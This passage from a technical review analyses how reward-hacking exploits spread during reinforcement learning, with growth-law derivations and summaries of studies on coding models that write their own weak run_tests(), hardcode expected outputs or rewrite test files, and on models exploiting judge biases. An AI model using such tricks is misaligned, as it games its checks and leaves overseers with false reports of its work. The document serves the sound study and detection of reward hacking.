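The simplest model of the spread is a policy that makes one choice per episode, between its ordinary behaviour and the exploit. It chooses the exploit with probability *p*, the exploit rate. If ordinary behaviour scores *b* on average and the payoff is *D*, then

$$\text{average score} = b + pD$$

In a large enough batch, a fraction *p* of the episodes contains the exploit, and chance can be ignored.

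Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general equation for how any trait of a policy changes in one update. It turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that each episode either has or lacks, such as an exploit, it reduces to

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

where ω₁ is the factor by which the update multiplies the probability of the exploit and ω₀ is the same factor for ordinary behaviour. The term p(1−p) measures how much the episodes differ from one another. It is zero if no episode contains the exploit, which is why training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Update rules differ in how the gap ω₁ − ω₀ depends on *p*.

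Under simple selection, candidates that use the exploit have a constant reproductive advantage over those that don't. If each one leaves twice as many copies, it does so whether such candidates are rare or common, and their share of the population, *p*, grows in proportion to p(1−p).

Policy gradients such as REINFORCE work differently, because they change a number inside the network instead of copying episodes. Let *z* be the network's preference for the exploit, with

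$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

The average score then rises with *z* at the rate Dp(1−p), and the plain gradient shifts *z* in proportion to that rate. Multiplying by dp/dz again gives the change in *p*, which is proportional to p²(1−p)². A rare exploit therefore spreads slowly, both because few episodes in the batch contain it and because a small shift in *z* hardly changes a probability close to zero. The natural gradient corrects for this insensitivity by dividing by p(1−p), which restores the selection law.

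Many language-model runs use a third rule. The model attempts the same task several times, and the program subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two possible scores, *D* apart, the standard deviation is D√(p(1−p)). Dividing the plain gradient by it leaves a shift in *z* proportional to √(p(1−p)), so *p* grows at a rate proportional to [p(1−p)]^(3/2). Some training recipes leave out the division. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which trains agents on simulated scientific discovery, only subtracts the mean score of eight attempts, so the plain law applies to it.

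The time from a small starting rate p₀ to onset follows from these laws. While *p* is small, the selection law raises ln *p* by one in each unit of time. The normalised law lowers 1/√p by one half, and the plain law lowers 1/p by one. For p₀ = 1/10,000, the results are:

| Update rule | Growth of *p* | Time to onset, roughly | Time for p₀ = 1/10,000 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or natural gradient | p(1−p) | ln(1/p₀) | 9 | 4.4 |
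| Gradient normalised within a group | [p(1−p)]^(3/2) | 2/√p₀ | 200 | 10.7 |
| Plain policy gradient | p²(1−p)² | 1/p₀ | 10,000 | 26.6 |

The table shows how sudden the rise looks compared with the wait before it. Under selection, going from 10 to 90 percent takes almost half as long as the wait before onset. Under the plain gradient, it takes only about 0.3 percent as long as the wait, so performance stays flat for a very long time and then appears to jump. The table doesn't show that selection is a thousand times faster than a plain gradient, because the unit of time includes the learning rate and other constants and isn't the same in every row.

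The laws also differ in how much rarity matters. If the exploit starts out a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, selection takes only about 14 units of time instead of 9, while the normalised gradient takes ten times as long and the plain gradient a hundred times as long.

A larger payoff *D* makes an exploit spread faster under the plain gradient, but *D* cancels out of the normalised gradient. With normalisation, an exploit worth one point therefore spreads as fast in this model as one worth a thousand, provided all ordinary episodes score the same. If their scores vary with a standard deviation *s*, that variation largely determines the divisor while the exploit rate *p* is below about (*s*/*D*)², and the exploit follows the same growth law as under the plain gradient. For a payoff of 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 100, this threshold is about 1 percent.

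### The same curve on two scales

Suppose the simulated walker's exploit raises its score from the usual 100 to 1,100, and spreads by the selection law from one episode in 10,000. The walker's average score starts at 100.1 and reaches 101 after 2.3 units of time, 110 after 4.6, 200 after 7.0, 600 after 9.2 and 1,000 after 11.4. On an ordinary plot, the line looks flat for about the first half of this time, then turns upwards and levels off near 1,100.

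On a logarithmic plot of the exploit rate, where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, the same run is a straight line. It climbs one step every 2.3 units and bends only when the exploit rate passes about 10 percent. Nothing in the training changed when the ordinary plot turned upwards. The exploit had been multiplying at the same rate from the beginning and had finally become common enough to affect the average.

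Only a count of the episodes that contain the exploit would reveal this. A logarithmic plot of the score would not, because the exploit adds so little to the walker's ordinary 100 points.

Under the plain gradient, growth speeds up. The exploit rate takes 5,000 units of time to double from one in 10,000, then 2,500 to double again, then 1,250. On a logarithmic scale, the curve steepens until the exploit is common. The normalised gradient falls between this pattern and steady multiplication, with each doubling taking about 29 percent less time than the one before. Plotting the exploit rate on a logarithmic scale could therefore help to show whether a jump came from steady multiplication or from acceleration.

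### What ranking does to a lucky episode

An evolution strategy does not use raw scores at all. When the program of Chrabaszcz and colleagues averages the best 50 of its 798 mutated copies, the copy in place *i* gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\ln(50.5) - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left(\ln(50.5) - \ln j\right)}$$

This gives weights of about 0.082 for the best copy, 0.068 for the second and 0.0002 for the fiftieth. The best copy gets the same weight whether it leads by one point or, as with the bug in Q\*bert, by almost a million. If the weights were proportional to raw scores instead, a copy with a million points among 49 with 10,000 each would get about two thirds of the total weight.

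One lucky episode therefore changes the policy little. The next network gets 8 percent of the random changes that made the lucky copy different, mixed with those of 49 other copies. An exploit that depends on precise movements may well stop working when the changes behind it are diluted this much. OpenAI's method also limits the influence of outliers, by ranking all copies on a scale from 0 to 1, so the best one counts only about twice as much as one in the middle.

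Ranking is much less of an obstacle once several copies use the exploit. Five exploiting copies at the top receive 31 percent of the weight, and ten receive 51 percent, though ten copies are only 1.25 percent of the population. If their random changes share a component that makes the exploit easier, averaging preserves it. The policy can then shift quickly, after a long period in which single discoveries barely changed it.

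A genetic algorithm that copies its parents whole, instead of averaging them, gives one lucky candidate far more influence. Suppose it keeps the best 50 of 1,000 candidates and makes 20 copies of each. If mutation doesn't break the exploit, one candidate becomes 20 in the next generation and 400 in the one after, and then all 50 parents use it. The exploit rate goes from 0.1 percent to 100 percent in three generations. Here too, the size of the payoff makes no difference as long as candidates with the exploit outscore the rest. Because the same chance discovery can spread very differently under different evolutionary methods, an account of a sudden discovery is hard to interpret if it doesn't say how the algorithm made new candidates from the parents.

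### How a plot changes the shape of a jump

The best-so-far curve jumps the first time the exploit occurs. In the example with a one-in-10,000 exploit, this happens after 10.5 updates on average, when the exploit rate may not have changed.

Averaging over several runs has the opposite effect and makes sudden jumps look gradual. Suppose ten runs each jump from 100 to 1,100 points in a single update, the first at update 100, the next at 200, and so on up to 1,000. Their average rises by 100 points every 100 updates and reaches 600 at update 500, although each run only ever scores 100 or 1,100.

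With random waits, the average is even more misleading. If each run has a 9.5 percent chance per update of making its jump, the share that has jumped after *t* updates is about

$$1 - 0.905^{\,t}$$

The average curve is steepest at the start and then gradually flattens. It looks like ordinary learning with diminishing returns, even though every individual run has a flat stretch and a sudden jump.

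Researchers can avoid this by plotting each run separately, as Soubki and colleagues do with faint lines behind the mean. They can also align the runs at the start of the jump before averaging, which preserves the jump's shape but discards its timing.

Smoothing blurs a single run in the same way. A moving average over 50 updates turns a vertical step into a ramp 50 updates long. If the window is centered on each update, the ramp begins 25 updates before the jump, and a reader could mistake it for an early warning. If the window covers only past updates, the curve reaches the halfway point about 25 updates late. A single lucky test that scores 1,100 instead of 100 shrinks to a 20-point bump.

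A published curve with a gentle slope is therefore weak evidence that an exploit spread gradually, unless it shows one run without smoothing.

### One leap or several rewarded steps

Many exploits need several actions in a row. Suppose one needs three moves, and an untrained agent makes each of them one time in a hundred. The complete sequence then happens in one episode in a million. If only the complete sequence earns reward, the agent can't start learning it until it first occurs, which takes about 1,000 updates on average at 1,000 episodes per update. The exploit also spreads slowly after that. Under the plain gradient, a sequence of *k* independent moves grows at about *k* times the rate of an equally rare single choice. With three moves and an initial probability p₀ of one in a million, onset takes roughly 1/(3p₀), or 330,000 units of time.

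Now suppose that each move earns the same payoff by itself. About ten episodes in the first batch contain the first move, so the agent starts learning it almost immediately. Raising its probability from 1 percent to one half takes a little over 100 units under the plain gradient. The agent then learns the second move and then the third, so the score climbs in three smaller steps instead of one large one. The whole exploit takes around 300 units, about a thousandth as many as before.

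With very many small steps, the staircase becomes a slope, as may have happened with Sims's tall, falling creatures.

An intermediate step toward an exploit can also lower the score. The simulated cheetah had to stumble before it could learn to cartwheel, and in Feldt's aircraft simulator, harder braking made the score worse until the number overflowed. Selection and gradients both push the agent away from these lower-scoring steps, so it has to get past them in a single change or by luck. Its score then jumps, even though the behaviour has intermediate stages.

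The same exploit can therefore appear suddenly in one run and gradually in another whose designers added intermediate rewards. This makes it risky to infer from a jump that the exploit was simple or hard to foresee.

### Plateaus that end without an exploit

Long flat stretches followed by a rise are common in reinforcement learning. *The RL Perceptron* presents an exactly solvable mathematical model of policy learning for agents with many inputs, such as screen pixels. In the model, learning is delayed when rewards are sparse, much as it is in the growth laws for a rare exploit. The model also has a trade-off between speed and accuracy that depends on how strict the reward condition is, and the same trade-off appears in experiments on versions of the games *Bossfight* and *Pong*.

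Performance may also jump for reasons other than sparse rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that looks for a piece of cheese in a grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and can be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region in a fixed way that passed through the cheese where possible, and later to go straight to the cheese. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible policy, fell in steps, and an estimate of the policy's complexity rose in steps at the same time.

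The two-choice model leaves out this complexity. In that model, the exploit is one ready-made option whose probability grows, whereas the cheese-seeking agent replaced one general way of moving with another. Some exploits may also involve that kind of replacement. But under both kinds of theory, legitimate learning can produce a plateau and a sharp rise, so the shape of a score curve is not enough to identify an exploit.

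### Theories of how a trait spreads

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints ranged from 10 to 90 percent across runs. Training lasted 100 updates, each with 16 new questions and eight answers per question.

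The researchers then gave the models wrong hints and measured how often they followed them. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. The equation's estimates, summed over the updates, closely matched the measured change. Following hints is a shortcut that spread because it tended to occur together with high rewards, though it is not a simulator exploit.

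This is good evidence that the bookkeeping works for a language model. Calculating how much the update changed each answer's probability requires the updated model, so this is not a forecast. The growth laws are meant to predict that change from *p* alone, so they need stronger assumptions.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several training pipelines and models. The two-choice model has only one such pressure, the payoff of the exploit, but a real trait can spread under several at once.

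*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking over behaviours that earn a high reward without any thought of reward. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be to favour it. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

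This prediction does not apply directly to simulator exploits. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it, from reward hacking, where it earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The circling boat in CoastRunners was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, since it had no concept of reward. A fault in one simulator's contact code is useless in any other environment, so more varied training would, if anything, slow the spread of that exploit. Such training would instead favour a general habit of looking for faults like this, but only in an agent capable of it.

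Starting probabilities also matter for competition between strategies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates what the research group calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". Under the plain gradient, a common strategy can pull ahead of a better one because the preference for each strategy shifts in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average score. Suppose an honest improvement worth 10 points starts at a probability of 10 percent, and an exploit worth 1,000 points starts at 0.01 percent. The initial push on the honest improvement is about nine times as strong as the push on the exploit. Simple selection would favour the exploit from the beginning, because it depends only on the payoff.

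### Where the simple models fail

The growth laws average out chance, which matters most when an exploit is rare. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi criticize replicator dynamics, the usual name for the selection law, for this in multi-agent training. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 episodes, the laws treat every batch of 1,000 as containing a tenth of an exploit, when about nine batches in ten contain none. If a single occurrence then shifts the preference *z* by 2, the exploit immediately becomes about seven times as likely, and the next occurrence comes about seven times sooner. A real run can therefore rise much faster than the smooth law predicts after one lucky batch, or stay flat for much longer.

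Small groups cause a larger error in the normalised law. With eight attempts per task and an exploit rate of one in 10,000, more than 99.9 percent of groups contain no exploit. If ordinary attempts all score the same, those groups contribute nothing to the update. In a group with exactly one exploit, that attempt gets a normalised score of √7, or about 2.6, whatever its payoff. The average push on *z* is then about 2.6*p* instead of √p, or 38 times smaller at this rate. The exploit rate follows the plain law until most groups contain an exploit, and onset takes about 3,800 units instead of 200. Groups of 64 would reduce this to about 1,300. An onset time of 2/√p₀ is realistic only if the groups are large enough to contain the exploit from the start.

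Training programs also limit how far the policy can move in one update. The *Openhagen Worlds* recipe clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so that an update gains nothing from pushing the ratio beyond a set range. Clipping can keep the probability growing by a steady factor when its growth would otherwise accelerate. If the exploit is a single action and the limit is 20 percent per update, its probability takes roughly 47 updates to rise from one in 10,000 to one half, however large the payoff.

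The same recipe penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. In the two-choice model, a penalty of strength β stops the spread at the rate where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{D/\beta}$$

For p₀ = 1/10,000, the exploit reaches onset only if its payoff is more than about 9.2 times β. With a smaller payoff, the curve levels off before onset, and the run may never show a jump even though the exploit has a positive payoff.

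A single value of *p* is a simplification. A language model that learns to cheat on one exercise may become more likely to cheat on others, and Deng and colleagues included this effect in the model they fitted to real runs. The payoff can also change. In hide-and-seek, it fell once the hiders learned to lock every box, so the exploit rate could rise and then fall. None of the three laws allows a rise followed by a fall.

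## What do closely logged language-model runs show?

The most complete records of how an exploit spreads come from language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. Instead of a simulator, these runs use a test program that executes the model's code and scores it. Researchers can leave a known loophole in the test program, keep a sound set of tests hidden from the model, and label every episode as correct, exploiting or wrong. They can then plot the exploit rate, which the published curves from games and simulated robots don't show. They can also repeat the run with a different random seed.

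A language model is trained on huge amounts of code before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have learned the exploit. Sims's evolved swimmers had to come across the arithmetic error by accident, but if a model's training data included programmers faking a test result, reinforcement learning only has to make the model more likely to do the same. Coding runs are therefore better evidence of how an exploit spreads than of how long a search takes to find a new one.

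### Two loopholes and 325 runs

Deng and colleagues closely logged 325 runs in which they trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The runs contain more than 19.3 million episodes and took about 9,000 hours on graphics processors. They cover 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, exercises and their order, learning rate, and number of answers per exercise.

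In 305 of the runs, the loophole is a missing function. The prompt (the text that sets the exercise) mentions a function called run_tests() that will evaluate the solution, but doesn't include its code. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the training software runs that version. In the other 20 runs, the prompt contains a few worked examples and an instruction to write minimal code that passes them. The software accepts code that passes only those examples, so the model can write the expected outputs into its answer.

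An answer earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the full tests or the weaker check. So a correct solution and a successful exploit earn the same score, and exploiting adds most to the expected score on exercises that the model can rarely solve.

The exploit rate measures slightly different things in the two sets. An answer with its own run_tests() counts as exploiting if that function is weaker than the real tests, even when the solution is correct, and failed attempts to cheat count too. A high rate in those runs therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped solving the exercises. The label for the visible examples is stricter, since it applies only to code that passes all of them and none of the hidden tests.

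### How SimHack forecasts a run

SimHack is a small program that imitates a training run without a neural network. For each prompt, it keeps only three probabilities, for a correct, an exploiting and any other answer. It estimates their starting values from up to 1,024 answers per prompt by the untrained model. At each simulated update, it takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws answers at random from their probabilities. It then scores each answer relative to the others for the same prompt, as the real update does, and adjusts the probabilities for every prompt. For a single prompt, the probability of an exploit is

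$$p_e = \frac{e^{z_e+\Delta_e}}{1+e^{z_c+\Delta_c}+e^{z_e+\Delta_e}}$$

where $z_c$ and $z_e$ describe the starting model. They are the logarithms of how many times likelier a correct or an exploiting answer is than any other answer. The shifts $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_e$ start at zero and record what training has changed. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, they follow

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t$$

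Here η depends on the learning rate, $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the shifts so far, and $b_t$ adds new ones. $A_t$ and $b_t$ both depend on all the answers just drawn, so a rewarded exploit on one exercise can make exploits more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fit the numbers that determine $A_t$ and $b_t$ to the labelled episodes of a few real runs.

According to the fitted numbers, exploiting spreads most from an exercise about colouring a grid. One exploiting answer returned the stored value 580986 for a five-by-five grid and zero for any size without a stored value. Among answers that passed only the visible examples, stored outputs were at first much rarer than ordinary mistakes, but they eventually dominated training.

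For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model with one recipe. They then used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger model, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each. SimHack's median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and its ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking. A forecast from five real runs of the same recipe was off by 23.5 percent, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

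Part of SimHack's lead in accuracy comes from the design of this comparison. The researchers split each recipe's ten runs into halves and used one half to forecast the other. If one half gets the late runs, the other gets the early ones, so the halves differ from each other by about twice as much as either differs from the middle of all ten. Even a forecast that hit this middle exactly would have had an error of roughly 12 percent, so SimHack did about as well as this test can measure. SimHack was hardly better than forecasts from real runs at predicting the step by which the earliest fifth of runs reach onset, which matters more to someone who wants to stop in time.

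SimHack also needs reference runs with the same pool of exercises and a loophole that somebody has already labelled, so it can't forecast an unknown exploit. The ten reference runs together took about 133 processor hours, against about 49 for each run of the larger model, so SimHack saves computing time when comparing three or more recipes.

### How much onset varies by chance

The 23.5 percent error also measures the role of chance, because it is the average difference in median onset between two sets of five runs that use the same recipe and differ only in random events. The difference was 9 percent when the exercises ran from easy to hard, and 45 percent when the exercises most prone to exploits came last. For one recipe it was zero, probably because most of its runs never reached onset. Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for such runs.

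The timing of the exploits in hide-and-seek and Q\*bert is based on three runs each and could easily have been quite different, because single runs presumably vary more than medians of five.

### More answers per prompt and a different order

When Deng and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64, onset could come earlier. Their explanation is that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, which the update can then reinforce. But an update with 64 answers per prompt uses four times as many episodes as one with 16, so onset after fewer updates may not mean onset after fewer episodes.

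The order of the exercises strongly affected when onset came. Starting with easy exercises, as many training programs do, brought onset earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard exercises then come together late in the run, when few correct answers compete with the exploit. They also used SimHack to choose four hand-designed orders. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later with these than with four ordinary orders, and before onset the models gave slightly more correct answers without exploiting. The exercises and the starting model were the same, so the initial exploit rate can't explain the delay.

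### When another model grades the answers

Tests can't grade an essay or a reply to a patient, so researchers often have another language model, the judge, score such answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. The judge's biases then become part of the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to the reward so they could measure when exploits appeared. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 points if a second judge found a favoured feature in the answer. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format.

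The researchers use two signals to determine onset. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the reward with the bonus and the ordinary judge's score. The other is the share of top-scoring answers in which a fixed pattern search finds the feature. Neither is fully reliable alone, because the pattern search could count ordinary uses of a favoured word and the gap depends on a second model's scoring. The researchers smooth both signals over five steps, then find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. They repeat this for all twelve combinations of a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a share of 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent, and report the most common step along with the full range.

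The bonus is 0.5 points, so a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16 to 24 percent of answers received it. Onset in this sense comes well before the exploit appears in half of the episodes.

| Task | Favoured feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
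| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps, before any exploit had spread. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. With a ratio of 0.53, for example, if 20 percent of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, about 12 percent of successful ones did.

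Features with a low ratio appeared later. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers, so it becomes more common as a by-product. Self-praise went with poor answers, and improving at the task worked against it. Within each task, the order of the onsets matches the order of the ratios exactly, but there were only three runs per task, and the ratio doesn't include how common each feature was at the start. During training, the model never exploited blessing phrases in the instruction task or the fixed format in the health task, which the researchers attribute to the rarity of these features.

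The ranges also show how abruptly the exploits spread. For particular words in health answers, all twelve combinations were met within four steps, but for the fixed format in the instruction task, meeting all twelve took 142 steps. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and the others in at least 95 percent. A larger bonus made onset earlier, but the format still took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent. An exploit that a model can't yet carry out reliably therefore spreads slowly even when the bonus for it is large.

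### Does the initial exploit rate predict onset?

Researchers disagree about how well the exploit rate before reinforcement learning predicts the onset of exploitation. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the rate is predictive. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, and rewarded it for using a specific word that the prompt didn't mention. The word stands in for an exploit, and a program can detect it without error.

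| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Above 1 percent, each doubling of the initial rate reduces the time needed by about three steps. The table suggests that rarity adds more time below 1 percent, where "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper", although Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flatter there. The figures for rare words are uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1 in 640, so the three rarest words may have appeared in just one, two and three sampled stories, which is too few to establish which word was really the rarest.

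In another experiment, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden word ("silver") the same and changed only how it scored the visible task. When an answer had to pass every check, which the model almost never managed, half of the answers contained the word after 38 steps. Reaching half took 77 steps when the score was an average over seven checks, which the model could gradually improve, and 47 steps when only one check was active and the model could already pass it every time. When a task is too hard or too easy, the model has nothing else to improve, so the hidden word determines which answers get reinforced.

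Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, changed the starting model instead. Their models had to combine given numbers into a target number and return both the solution and the file that tested it, which let them rewrite the test. Only two of eight models learned to exploit this without help. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 percent of these solutions, fewer than 200, cheated. The exploit rate was still close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but several models started exploiting within 100 steps, and two peaked at 80 to 90 percent. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and retrained one of these two, its rate stayed near zero.

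In a further test with three small models, fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, of which 10 or 20 percent cheated, led to earlier exploits than fine-tuning on a set with 5 percent. This supports the view that the initial tendency to cheat matters. But one of the three, Qwen2.5-3B, had reached an exploit rate of about 60 percent without fine-tuning, and levelled off at about 19 percent after fine-tuning on the 5 percent set. Perhaps it learned to solve the puzzles honestly from the other 95 percent of the examples. Another model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, hardly ever exploited the loophole even after fine-tuning on the original set. Khalifa and colleagues smoothed their curves with a rolling average, so they are better evidence of which models exploited the test than of how abruptly the exploits began.

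A model can also know about an exploit without using it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used open models to repeat a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned four models on about 70,000 invented documents that described three ways to cheat a coding test. The models learned the facts but, without encouragement, were mostly no more inclined to cheat than before. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests in each of two runs, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. When the prompt described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. In one run, an Olmo model learned the exploit and later lost it, which is inconsistent with all of the simple growth laws.

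Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's result but are more sceptical, because in their runs a model with a higher initial rate could take longer to reach onset. The two findings are compatible. Prime Intellect compared words while keeping the model and training recipe fixed, so little besides rarity varied. Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes, where the initial rate is only one of several influences on the time to onset.

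A study from November 2026 shows what else to measure. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with judges that sometimes accepted nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. They multiplied how often the starting model produced each kind of nonsense by how often the judge accepted it:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f$$

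Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per update. It equals *Npf*, where *N* is the number of answers per update, *p* is the share that contain the pattern and *f* is the rate at which the judge accepts them. If 4 percent of 256 answers are a lone "{", a judge that accepts it 63 percent of the time rewards about 6.5 of them per update, and one that accepts it 13 percent of the time rewards about 1.3.

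Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to an exploit. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the most accepted pattern came first in only six and the most frequent in only two. Lyu and colleagues use an early threshold for when an exploit takes hold, a lasting rise of five percentage points. The step at which this happened was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long. This is close to the growth law for a plain policy gradient.

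The researchers had to plant the patterns in the model's fine-tuning data to get any exploits within 300 steps. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one of these patterns. Prime Intellect argues that rare exploits are slow to emerge, not impossible, but they can take longer than any realistic training run. Even if the judge accepted every such answer, the original model would be rewarded for them fewer than 0.03 times per update on average. Each exploit that took hold in the main runs had first been rewarded at least 234 times. At a constant rate of 0.03 per update, that would take nearly 8,000 updates.

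Problem difficulty also affected whether exploits appeared in these runs. In 12 pairs of runs that shared a judge and random seed but differed in difficulty, seven pairs produced an exploit only on the hard problems, and none produced one only on the easy problems. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so the update reinforces it strongly. Prime Intellect's planted word also spread fast on a task that was too easy, probably because its bonus was added to the ordinary reward. Adding "silver" could raise the reward for even a perfect answer, whereas in mathematics a lone "{" could earn no more than a correct answer.

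### Changes that the exploit rate does not show

Two models with the same exploit rate can also be at different stages. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems with three loopholes. The share of answers that passed the faulty tests climbed to 86 percent, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. The exploit rate reached a lasting 25 percent around step 164, about 60 steps after the pass rate on the complete tests began to fall. During those 60 steps, more answers passed the faulty tests but only some of the complete ones.

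At each saved stage of training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of exploiting solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Among stages with an exploit rate below 5 percent, the rate 20 steps later was 37 percent where the model often explained the exploit correctly and 5 percent where it rarely did. On curves averaged over runs, the share of correct explanations passed 35 percent about 40 steps before the exploit rate passed 25 percent. This lead is approximate because the researchers chose the 35 percent mark to describe the curves.

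They also took a model that already exploited the faulty tests and switched it to the complete tests for 80 steps. Its exploit rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but its explanations hardly changed. When they restored the faulty tests, the rate passed 25 percent after 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model. The remaining 3 percent may have contributed to this faster rise, since the original model presumably started with a lower rate.

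The earliest exploits, however, may not involve any such understanding. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of cheating and measured how often it exploited coding tests of kinds that weren't in the examples. The rate rose from about 0.03 percent at the first checkpoint to 61 percent at the last. Four kinds of exploit never appeared in the early samples but together later reached 44 percent. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7 percent later in training. Ordinary reasoning seemed to have produced the early exploits by accident. The model learned from examples rather than reward, so it's uncertain whether the same shift happens in reinforcement learning.

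## Did any signal come before the jump?

An exploit can seem to arrive without warning because no signal existed, because nobody recorded one, or because nobody looked. GenProg probably gave no signal, because deleting the target files raised every score at once. In Q\*bert, there may have been a signal that nobody published. The evolution strategy scored 798 mutated copies in every generation to rank them, so if a copy used the bug, the program briefly stored a score close to a million, but the published curves cover only the current network. In the StarCraft case, the agents' behaviour was visible, but the team mistook the rising reward for progress.

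A precursor is most useful if it changes before the exploit first occurs, because researchers can then fix the fault before training reinforces the exploit. Most candidate precursors can only change later, between first occurrence and onset, while the exploit is rare but spreading.

### Rare high scores

Suppose a run plays 1,000 episodes per update, and ordinary scores average 1 (the baseline) with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of a batch then has a standard error of 0.3/√1000, or about 0.0095. An exploit with rate *p* and payoff *D* raises the average by *pD*. If a researcher sets an alarm at three standard errors, it goes off when

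$$p = \frac{3 \times 0.3}{D\sqrt{1000}} \approx \frac{0.028}{D}$$

The exploit rate has to reach about 14 percent when the exploit's reward is 0.2, but when the reward is 1,000, a single exploit episode raises the average by about 105 standard errors.

Other statistics of the same batch shift at different exploit rates. The last three columns of the table give the rate at which each one moves by three standard errors, assuming ordinary scores follow a bell curve.

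| Payoff (multiples of baseline) | Typical score with the exploit | Average | 99th percentile | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 14% | 34% | Never |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.3% | 0.6% | One episode |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | One episode | 0.6% | One episode |

The highest of 1,000 ordinary scores is usually about 2. A single exploiting episode therefore shows up in the maximum if the payoff is twice the baseline, but not if the payoff is 0.2. For small payoffs, the average is the best of these statistics, but it still detects exploits poorly.

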